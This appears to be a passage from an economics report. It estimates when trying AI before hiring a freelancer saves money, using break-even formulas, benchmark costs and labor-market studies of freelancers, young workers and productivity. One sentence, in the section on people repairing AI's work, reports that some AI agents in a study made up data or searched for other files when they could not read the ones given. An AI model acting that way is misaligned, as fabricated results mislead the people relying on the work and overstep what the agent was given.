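| Chance of success | Expected cost | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, July 2026) | $670 | $70 more |
| 27.5% (break-even) | $600 | The same |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026, if it cost as much to run) | $517 | $83 less |
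| 60% (a class of projects that suits AI) | $405 | $195 less |

However, $150 was Fable 5's spending limit, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't give the model's average spending. If that average was below about $80, trying Fable 5 first would have saved money on a $600 project even at 15.8%. We therefore can't tell whether July's best model was already worth trying on a typical project of that price.

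The cost of checking is uncertain too. Three evaluators on the Remote Labor Index together spend about 34 minutes on a deliverable, which costs about $15 if their time is worth $26 an hour. Unlike a client, though, they can compare it with a professional's finished work. On GDPval, professionals needed 109 minutes to assess a model's work, and Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86. If checking costs $86, the break-even rate in the example rises from 27.5% to 39%.

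Trying the AI first is more likely to save money on expensive projects if the costs of running the AI and checking its work grow more slowly than the project's price. With the same $165 of costs and a 15.8% success rate, it saves money on average only on projects above about $1,044. On a $200 project, the index's median, the AI would have to succeed 82.5% of the time to break even at those costs. The AI would probably cost less to run on a small project, so the required rate would be lower.

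The formula also assumes that the freelancer starts from scratch after the AI fails. If she can use part of the failed draft, she may charge less. At Fable 5's July success rate, a 14% discount would be enough for the client to break even.

### When a bad deliverable gets through

So far, the client has caught every failure. Let m be the chance that the check misses a bad deliverable, and L the total loss if the client uses it, including the cost of replacing it. The expected cost becomes

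a + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

Suppose that AI completes 60% of a certain kind of $600 project and that the check misses one bad deliverable in ten. If each miss is a wrong measurement in a bathroom plan that costs $5,000 to fix after the builder has started, the expected cost rises from $405 with a perfect check to $581, only $19 less than the freelancer's price. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge missed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad deliverables. With a 12% miss rate, the expected cost would be $616, more than the freelancer's price.

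More careful checking catches more errors but costs more. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this trade-off in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They assume that the first few minutes of checking catch the obvious errors, and that finding the rest requires slower work, such as redoing a calculation or asking an expert. Beyond some point, further checking costs more than it saves.

The person who decides how much to check the AI's work may also not bear the full loss when it fails. In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. With their numbers, the employer always does worse if the worker passes on the AI's output unchecked instead of doing the task herself. But the worker does better whenever the task would take her more than 1.4 units of effort, on a scale where the least efficient worker needs 5, because she avoids all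 the work and bears only part of the loss when the AI fails. An employer that counts only the hours saved could mistake this for a gain in productivity.

### Why "100 times cheaper" became 1.18 times

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, it said that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and what OpenAI charges developers to use them, not the time people spend overseeing the model, asking for changes and fitting the result into their work.

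Patwardhan and colleagues included checking and repair in their analysis, using the same formula as above. They assumed the professional would redo the task unless the model's work was better than a person's. On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361. The dollar figures below are approximate conversions of their published ratios.

| Model, 2025 | Win rate | Cost of the AI alone | One try, then a person | Repeated tries |
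|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $400 | $680 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $340 | $295 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $320 | $245 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $305 | $220 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before counting checking and repair. When it got one try at each task and a person redid the failures, it was only 1.18 times cheaper, and the time fell from 404 minutes to about 360. Even if GPT-5 had been free, the client would have saved only another 76 cents per task. Cheaper checking or a higher success rate would have helped far more. GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, but using it lost money because its win rate was below the break-even rate of about 24%.

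In the last column, the professional has the model retry until she is satisfied. If each attempt has the same chance of success, she needs 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of (a + r)/p. This is less than H exactly when a single try would save money, so repetition increases the savings from a good model and the losses from a poor one. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve her instructions after each failure, which should raise the chance of success. But the model may be unable to do some tasks, and she would pay for another check each time it failed.

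The savings also depend on what the professional will accept. If she rejected only the work that experts rated unfit for use, she would accept about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables, and the expected cost would drop to about $152, less than half of what she would charge to do the task herself.

But the analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in nearly 2% of GPT-5's work. If checks missed a tenth of these and each missed mistake cost about $30,000, the average saving of $54 from a single try would disappear. Supervisors would often review a professional's work too, and leaving out that cost makes AI look worse by comparison. The analysis covers only OpenAI's models because Patwardhan and colleagues couldn't get comparable costs for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

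OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) reports that the model did GDPval tasks for less than 1% of what professionals cost, though it mentions the need for human oversight. If checking still cost $86, the expected cost with GPT-5.2 would be about $270 if only wins counted as successes, or $195 if ties did too. Those savings of 25% and 46% are substantial but far below 99%.

### Autoflation

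The Remote Labor Index has its own measure of savings, called autoflation. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole collection of projects, if someone uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H_i, A_i) / Σ H_i

Here H_i is the professional's price for project i, and A_i is the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that completes it. If every AI system fails at a project, A_i is infinite, so the formula uses the professional's price. The formula leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the cost of checking.

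Suppose freelancers charge $600 for each of 1,000 projects, and an AI system that costs $150 per project completes 158 of them. The AI saves $450 on each success, so autoflation is 11.9% of the total freelance cost. But a client who tried the AI on all 1,000 projects, spent $15 checking each result, and hired freelancers for the 842 failures would pay 11.7% more than if she had hired freelancers for everything.

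Autoflation is the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects AI will complete and which system to use for each. It is therefore an upper limit on what clients could save by choosing between AI and a freelancer for each project. It also shows how the lowest possible price of a fixed set of projects changes over time, as a price index does for a basket of goods. But adding another AI system to the comparison can never lower autoflation, however often that system fails.

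### When people repair the AI's work

Instead of paying a freelancer to start again, a client can use a service in which people correct the AI's work. On Toloka's service, Tendem, an AI agent asks the client questions, plans the job and does the routine parts. A human expert supervises the risky steps and takes over when the agent gets stuck. For Toloka's 94 test tasks from late 2025, *Tendem* compares the service with the Upwork freelancers on cost as well as quality:

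| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% |
| Median cost | $32 | $50 |
| Average cost | $69.20 | $48.00 |
| Average cost per good deliverable | $93 | $90 |
| Median time | 16.4 hours | 35 hours |

Tendem's median cost was 36% lower, but its average cost was 44% higher because a few tasks needed so much human work. A client who sent in all 94 tasks would have to pay for those too. The cost per good deliverable, calculated from the other figures, was almost the same for both. Tendem's costs include only labor and AI use, so customers would presumably pay more once Toloka added a profit margin. Even in the vendor's own test, the hybrid service didn't clearly save money, though it was faster and more reliable.

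People who use AI within their own work may do better. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers working on 16 tasks, such as analyzing data and designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The agents cost 90.4% to 96.2% less than the freelancers but did worse work. Some made up data, or searched for other files when they couldn't read the ones they had. Checking for such errors is expensive because someone has to trace plausible numbers back to their source.

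The freelancers could use AI themselves. When they used it to help with steps in their usual way of working, their efficiency improved by 24.3%. When they used it to automate the work, they were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Wang and colleagues didn't assign people to use AI in one way or the other, so differences between the workers or tasks may explain part of the gap. Newer models' output probably also needs less debugging. It makes sense that AI would save time on single steps before it does on whole tasks, since the worker can check a small result quickly and do the rest herself.

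### Profitable use with a low average success rate

Clients don't have to give AI a random selection of their projects. Suppose a company has 100 projects at $600 each. AI can complete 60% of one group of 20 projects but only 5% of the other 80, so its average success rate is 16%, about the same as Fable 5's in July. With the same $165 for AI and checking, the company has three options:

| Choice | Total cost |
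|---|---|
| Hire freelancers for all 100 | $60,000 |
| Try AI first on all 100 | $66,900 |
| Try AI first only on the 20 that suit it | $56,100 |

Learning which projects suit AI costs the company money. Each attempt at a project from the weaker group adds $135 to the expected cost, so ten attempts would add $1,350. The savings on seven projects from the stronger group would cover that. A company that orders similar work every month could recover the cost quickly, but someone who needs a single animation couldn't.

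AI can also be worth trying at a very low success rate if the attempt and the check are cheap. If a product description costs 50 cents to generate and check, and a writer would charge $20, AI breaks even by succeeding 2.5% of the time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the formula. It also helps explain why the Remote Labor Index, which has long projects and no content writing, is a poor guide to everyday use.

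Many people who use AI would never have paid a professional for the same work. For them, whether AI is worth trying depends on the cost of an attempt and the value of the result, not on what a freelancer would charge. For example, a café owner might value a new menu design at $30 and have no intention of paying a designer $200, so her using AI takes no work from a designer. If an attempt and a quick check cost her $2, AI is worth trying as long as it succeeds more than about 7% of the time.

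## Do these measures match what has happened to jobs?

The measures match only in part. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers in the fields that exposure indices rate highest have lost contracts compared with other freelancers, and employment has also weakened among young US employees in exposed occupations. But among workers of all ages, employment has grown only slightly more slowly in exposed occupations than in others. US unemployment also fell during 2026, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose tenfold.

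### Fewer contracts for exposed freelancers

Any effect of AI on jobs should appear early in freelance markets, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared how the number of contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in lines of work with more and less direct exposure to chatbots, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues.

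Contracts per freelancer fell by about 7% in translation, the most exposed category, relative to an unexposed category such as audio and music production. In the last four quarters of the data, the relative fall was 9.6%. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to exposure, so most freelancers lost less. The median freelancer's exposure was 0.22, compared with 0.80 for translators, which implies a fall of about 2%.

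Some translators probably lost more than 7% of their work. Over half of the quarterly contract counts are zero, so Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count before taking logarithms. For a translator with two contracts a quarter, the 7% fall therefore applies to three, which means a loss of 0.21 contracts, or about a tenth of her actual work. Audio workers, the comparison group, may also have lost work to AI. The exposure ratings cover language models, but audio was one of the few areas where AI systems completed Remote Labor Index projects in 2025. If AI also reduced demand for audio work, the gap between audio and translation understates the total effect.

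The main rival explanation is competition from new freelancers. The sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. If AI helped thousands of newcomers to offer translation, established translators would lose contracts even if clients bought as much translation as before. In a survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year, so more competition is plausible. The sample also leaves out people who closed their accounts. If they did so because they had no work, the measured fall would be too small.

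Siddiq and Zhang also studied who got the contracts. In exposed categories, freelancers' credentials, reputations and self-descriptions predicted how much work they got less well than before, while their hourly rates predicted it slightly better. Work also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. One reading is that clients now expect AI to even out the quality of the work and see less reason to pay for experience. An expert translator could then lose income even if the total number of translation contracts stayed the same.

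Earlier studies found effects of very different sizes. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings up to July 2023, in which postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to manual work. Oxford Internet Institute's *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025) announced a larger study of more than three million postings, which found that demand for skills such as writing and translation was 20% to 50% below its expected trend. The drop was sharpest for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

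These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The number of jobs posted can differ from the number of people hired, and a study of a few skills that AI can replace will find a larger effect than one that averages over many freelancers. But *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) points out that the studies share a weakness, because the researchers couldn't observe the firms that posted the jobs. They could see that a client had stopped asking for translations, but not whether the client had switched to ChatGPT, hired an employee or run out of money.

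### Two explanations for the same small contracts

Upwork's management attributed a slowdown in early 2026 to both AI and the economy. On the company's first-quarter earnings call, which Intrinsic Alpha transcribed, chief executive Hayden Brown said that AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less since late February, as AI tools replaced simple tasks. She blamed war and geopolitical instability for a slowdown in larger contracts. According to index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, chief financial officer Erica Gessert said on the same call that customers had mentioned tariffs, energy prices and interest rates, and that this economic pressure was also strongest on contracts below $500.

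Both explanations could be true, and Upwork's figures don't separate them. Very small businesses buy many of these contracts. They are likely to feel a rise in costs first, and they also have the most to gain from a cheap chatbot. Upwork considers the total effect small. Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Brown called AI "marginally a net headwind" for now and expects it to help the company in the long run.

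Outside counts of Upwork's postings show a wider decline. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million postings by the data company Vollna, which found that 11 of 12 categories shrank in 2025. GigRadar (2026), a company that sells software to freelancers, counted postings by price. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* is the source for how much clients spent.

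| Measure of Upwork activity | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing postings | 2025 | −32% | Huxiu |
| IT and networking postings | 2025 | −27% | Huxiu |
| Translation postings | 2025 | −20% | Huxiu |
| All postings | First half of 2026 | −19.1% | Huxiu |
| Entry-level postings | First half of 2026 | −29.3% | Huxiu |
| Postings of $5,000 or more | Second quarter of 2026 | −18.8% | GigRadar |
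| Active clients | Second quarter of 2026 | −4% | PYMNTS |
| Total client spending | Second quarter of 2026 | −3.6% | PYMNTS |

IT and networking fell further than translation, which should have fallen the most if exposure to AI were the main cause. The decline in nearly every category looks more like a weak market, with AI making it worse in some places. GigRadar also found that postings under $100 fell less than those in any other price range. This is evidence against the idea that AI is simply replacing the cheapest work first, though it doesn't quite contradict Upwork, which was describing activity on all contracts up to $500.

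Spending fell much less than postings did. The average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours, and spending per active client rose by 5%. Some clients may have combined several small jobs into one larger job, which would reduce the number of postings but not the amount of work.

### Larger budgets for AI-related work

Some of the remaining demand is for work that involves AI. A November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same subcategory and month, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

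So the projects were bigger, but an hour of work paid about the same. In June 2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* had reported that AI-related work paid over 40% more per hour. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one covers what freelancers received and the later one what clients offered. Still, the most likely explanation for most of the difference is that AI-related work is concentrated in fields that pay well anyway, such as software.

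The 2026 study covers prices and hours up to April and doesn't establish that AI made the projects larger. Clients with big projects may be more likely to mention AI. OpenAI and Upwork also both benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers. The new work may not go to the people who lost the old work. Huxiu reports that nearly half of AI-related IT projects ask for expert-level freelancers, and those projects are little help to someone who used to translate brochures.

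### How can demand fall when AI fails most projects?

In late 2025, the best AI system completed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, yet demand for freelance work exposed to AI had begun to fall about three years earlier. One reason is that a client can do a small job herself with AI's help instead of hiring a freelancer, even if AI can't do the whole job alone.

Suppose the owner of a small hotel used to pay a translator $60 to put her web page into German, and now uses ChatGPT instead. Its first version has an awkward heading and the wrong breakfast hours. An evaluator would reject it, but the owner spends ten minutes correcting it with the chatbot and publishes it. The translator loses the contract even though the AI failed to do the job alone. The owner may also accept a plainer translation than a professional would deliver, because it is nearly free.

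This kind of substitution can remove many contracts but little spending. For example, a market with 100 small jobs at $100 each and 20 large ones at $2,000 each has 120 contracts worth $50,000. If clients did 30 of the small jobs themselves, the number of contracts would fall by 25%, but spending would fall by only 6%, to $47,000. AI might still be unable to complete any of the large projects. Upwork's figures for 2026 show a similar difference between postings and spending, although the weak economy and combined projects could also produce it.

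The Remote Labor Index was never likely to detect this, because it leaves out content writing and consists mostly of larger jobs.

### Young employees in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on employees comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which found that employment had fallen since ChatGPT's release among young US workers in exposed occupations, but not among older workers or in less exposed occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) continues their work with payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers. The June 2026 update follows 25,000 firms that stayed in the records for the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupation was known. The update again uses Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

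| Age group | Yearly employment growth, most exposed occupations | Yearly employment growth, least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 22 to 25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |

From November 2022 to April 2026, the rates for workers aged 22 to 25 imply that their employment fell by about 12% in exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed ones. Employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer service workers, and rose among young home health aides. Everyone leaves this age group within four years, so firms could have caused the whole fall by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

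One rival explanation is that interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, hurt office employers more than nursing agencies. Another is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped recruiting juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry. That makes both explanations less convincing, although companies in other industries may also have hired too many programmers. The sample includes only firms that existed for all five years, so it leaves out any young people whom newer companies hired.

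Remote work is harder to rule out, because the jobs AI can help with can often be done from home. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review, Lambert and Schindler (2026) also found that juniors' share of hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but remote work could explain the decline. Tucker (2026) found that early-career hiring dropped right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the drop may have begun earlier.

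Comparing firms is a more direct test, since interest rates affect both firms that use AI and firms that don't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) made this comparison using US résumés and job postings. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Employers also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from ads for junior jobs. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such difference between firms in Denmark, where young workers followed the same pattern as in the United States whether or not their employer encouraged the use of AI.

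The Danish result seriously challenges the AI explanation but does not disprove it. Employees may use AI without their employer's encouragement, and that encouragement may have little effect. The American firms that adopted AI may also have differed from the others in ways that affected junior hiring, such as by being generally quicker to cut costs.

### Why total employment looks normal

Several studies find little or no effect on total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) reached the same conclusion after adjusting for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) also found no effect. Johnston and Makridis (2026), using data up to 2024, found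 that employment had grown more in exposed sectors.

Both these results and the losses among young workers can be true. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022. If 38% of them worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, the same share as among workers of all ages, a 12% fall in their employment there would remove about 16,000 jobs from a sample of 4.6 million, or 0.35%. Economists could easily miss a loss that small in a survey of all workers. Gains elsewhere could also hide it, for example if cheaper services bring in more customers and firms need more experienced staff.

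The newest official figures show no sign of mass displacement. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. Employment grew by an average of only 58,000 jobs a month over the previous six months, but Berger points out that the labor force is also growing slowly. It grew by about 337,000 people in a year, compared with more than a million the year before, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady than it once did.

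Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is taking jobs. Low unemployment doesn't rule it out either, because a freelancer who loses half her contracts still counts as employed, and so does a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The dashboard combines such cuts with average salaries to estimate lost wages in each state. The Center for AI Safety presents the count alongside rising Remote Labor Index scores, but the two are largely unrelated. Nobody has shown that AI does the work of the people who lost those jobs.

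A company has reasons to blame AI for layoffs whether or not AI caused them. Investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. "Because of AI" can also mean that the company has automated the work, expects to automate it next year, or needs the money to buy computing power. In the last case, workers lose their jobs without AI doing any of their tasks.

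An announcement also comes with no comparison group. If a company with falling sales dismisses 500 support staff and says a chatbot will replace them, we need to know how many support staff a similar company without a chatbot dismissed to estimate AI's effect. If that company dismissed 400, AI accounts for about 100 of the 500 cuts.

The count could also be too low. The Center for AI Safety notes that the count covers only companies that name AI in regulatory filings. It leaves out freelancers who lost clients and graduates who weren't hired, the groups for which other evidence of an effect is strongest. The dashboard doesn't subtract the wages of people who found new jobs, or count jobs that AI created. 100,000 is less than 0.1% of the 148 million US jobs that OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers.

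### Which measure predicts outcomes best?

Exposure ratings have matched changes in jobs best so far, partly because economists have tested them the most. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023 without using employment data, and the ratings have since helped to identify the freelance categories and young workers that lost work. But experienced workers in the same occupations lost little or no work, and the ratings can't explain this difference because each occupation has one rating for workers of all ages.

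The share of AI use that is automation may be more informative, because it separates handing a task over to AI from working on it with AI, which is called augmentation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grouped young workers' occupations by how people use Claude for them. Employment fell or grew more slowly where a larger share of use was automation, but it had no clear relationship with the share that was augmentation. We would expect this pattern if people lose jobs to AI mainly when it takes over whole tasks.

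The timing makes this evidence weaker than it seems. The records of use come from a March 2026 Anthropic report, while the employment changes go back to November 2022. Use that automates tasks therefore didn't predict most of those changes and may partly result from them, since a manager with fewer junior staff has more reason to give junior tasks to Claude. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also doesn't test this kind of use directly against exposure. The hotel owner's conversation about her German web page would probably count as augmentation because she and the chatbot corrected the text together, even though a translator lost the work.

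Scores on the Remote Labor Index have been a poor guide to the timing of job losses. They were close to zero when freelancers were already losing contracts, and unemployment fell in 2026 as the scores rose. Employers may need years to act on what AI can do, so the scores may still be relevant. But the index has too few projects in each category to show whether demand fell most in the categories where AI does best.

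GDPval would suit that test better because it has 30 tasks per occupation. Economists could take the win-or-tie rates from one year and check whether young workers' employment fell most in the highest-scoring occupations the year after. They could run the same test on exposure ratings and automating use from the same starting date.

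## How should these measures enter forecasts of job losses?

A forecast of job losses can start with a test score or an exposure rating, but the forecaster also has to estimate how much of the work is worth automating, how fast clients and employers will adopt AI, how much more they will buy if prices fall, and what the affected workers will do instead. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models how organizations divide tasks between people and AI, treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. Researchers have little data on most of these stages.

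### From a score to a lost job

Suppose that AI can do half of the paid hours in architectural rendering, that 60% of those hours are worth automating, and that 40% of clients have adopted AI for this purpose. AI then replaces 12% of the paid hours (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4). The price of a render falls by slightly less, say 10%, because running and checking the AI costs money.

The effect on human work now depends on how clients respond to the lower price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients order 5% more renders and people's paid hours fall by 7%. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients order 17% more and people's hours rise by 3%. Both figures for hours assume that AI takes the same share of the new orders as of the old ones. The same score can therefore lead to a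 forecast of losses or gains. Even a 7% fall in hours needn't put 7% of the freelancers out of work, since some would have retired anyway and others can move to different tasks.

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI can do | Remote Labor Index and GDPval for the work they cover, exposure ratings for the rest | Tests of work that involves clients, colleagues or unwritten knowledge |
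| Share worth automating | Break-even calculations from success rates and costs | Average running and checking costs for the newest models |
| Speed of adoption | Records of AI use and surveys | Whether AI does the whole job or helps a worker |
| Response of demand to lower prices | None of the three families of measure | Elasticities for work that AI makes cheaper |
| Movement of workers to other tasks | None of the three families of measure | What people do after they lose the work |

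Comparing costs can rule out almost all the tasks that machines are able to do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks take up 34% of working hours. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A forecast of warehouse job losses that used only the three-quarters figure would therefore be wrong by decades. The 0.3% figure doesn't apply to office work, because software costs far less to run than robots.

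Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys measure different things. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, 15% of workers used AI daily as of May 2026. S&P Global reports an average adoption rate of 50% across 38 business uses, such as summarizing and translating, but only 22% of AI projects aim for full autonomy. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do a project alone, which most of these businesses aren't trying to achieve.

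A forecaster needs other sources for the last two steps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its exposure measures don't account for how demand responds when AI lowers prices. Demand elasticities from earlier technologies are available for some industries, but they may not predict the effect of a large price drop. If translation became much cheaper, for example, people who had never bought any might start to.

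Forecasts of automated hours differ from forecasts of lost jobs in large part because workers can move to other tasks or occupations. McKinsey forecasts that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035 (Estrada, 2026). It also forecasts that roughly 11 million workers would need a new occupation, which is about 7% of the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's analysis of the US workforce. The other affected workers would presumably keep their occupation and do different tasks within it. Many of the 11 million lack the skills or credentials for a new occupation, so the 7% figure understates how worrying the forecast is for them.

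### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied several of these steps together in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He was estimating how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is what an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) both describe his inputs:

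1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, according to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.
2. Businesses could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision.
3. AI makes workers 27% more productive at these tasks, according to experiments with writers and call center staff.
4. Labor accounts for 57% of the cost of the tasks.

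Multiplying 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 gives 0.70%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* quotes Acemoglu's upper limit as 0.66%, which the same formula gives if labor's share of the cost is 53%. With either figure, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

The labor AI saves matters more for jobs than the productivity gain. If AI saves 27% of the labor on 4.6% of tasks, it saves about 1.2% of all labor over a decade, before any change in demand. A job loss of that size would be hard to notice in national employment figures.

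### Does Acemoglu underestimate AI?

The estimate that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks is the easiest to criticize, because it is based on camera systems, which cost much more to install than a chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which has the same main title as the later 2025 study, argues that any task a language model can do will almost certainly be profitable to automate, because the model costs so little to run. Counting all exposed tasks as profitable to automate, instead of 23%, raises Acemoglu's result from 0.7% to 3.1%. But that argument leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work, so the right share is probably well above 23% and below 100%.

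The two studies also replace Acemoglu's 27% with gains from their own experiments, which they project forward to allow for better models.

| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share profitable | Productivity gain on those tasks | Labor's share of cost | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Experiment with translators, 2024 | 19.9% | 100% | 61.2% | 57% | 6.95% |
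| Experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 | 19.9% | 100% | 175.1% | 57% | 19.9% |

In the 2025 experiment, more than 500 professionals did tasks with one of 13 AI models or without AI. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed rate per task. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8%, which would make AI-assisted workers 175% more productive than unassisted ones by the middle of the decade.

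The figure in the last row of the table is too high because Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64% less time, and with a 64% saving the formula gives 7.2%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. The true gain would be somewhat larger if businesses did more of the tasks that had become cheaper. The experiment's tasks took only 20 to 60 minutes, and for tasks with several steps and outside actions, the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. But the models had no tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

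*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more generally that Acemoglu used exposure ratings and experiments from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and assumed they would hold for ten years, although hardly anyone in 2018 would have rated graphic design or creative writing as exposed. He also left out new tasks, faster scientific research, and improvements to work that machines already do. Such improvements matter because much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from better machines, such as those for making steel. But in Acemoglu's model, they always raise wages, so a forecaster could accept this part of the objection and expect much more growth than Acemoglu does without expecting more job losses.

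Other economists have put different numbers into the formula or not used it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40% of labor income is exposed, about twice Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and expect it to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, gives Aghion and Bunel's full range as 0.68 to 1.3 points, so even their lowest estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's.

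Records of use can partly test Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6%. *AI Economics* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's January 2026 estimate and finds that workers already use Claude for tasks worth about 18% to 20% of the US wage bill. Anthropic assumes that workers who use Claude for a task have already judged it worthwhile. If so, AI has passed Acemoglu's ten-year limit in less than two years. But a task may count as covered even when few of the people who do it use Claude, so the true share of automated work could still be below 4.6%. Anthropic's estimate of the yearly productivity gain also falls from 1.8 percentage points to between 0.7 and 1.2 once it allows for Claude's failures and bottlenecks in other tasks.

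### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

A bottleneck is a task that limits total output. If an architect's drawings come to take almost no time but she still has to visit every site, the number of visits she can make limits how many buildings she can finish. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) represents this with an elasticity of substitution below 1, which means that extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another.

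Suppose that a practice depends equally on drawings (D) and site visits (V), with an elasticity of 0.5. Its output is then

output = 2 / (1/D + 1/V)

If drawings (D) and visits (V) both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes drawings ten times as plentiful and the number of visits stays the same, output rises to 1.82. Even unlimited drawings could not raise output above 2, because the visits, which AI can't do, limit the total.

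The same shortage makes site visits more valuable. One more visit now adds 3.3 times as much output as before, so people who can do visits should be able to charge more. Drafters who lose their drawing work may retrain to do visits, which would bring the price of a visit back down. If robots or remote cameras eventually handle the visits too, the architect loses her advantage. Her pay could rise for years while AI takes over more of her job, then fall quickly as the last parts of it are automated.

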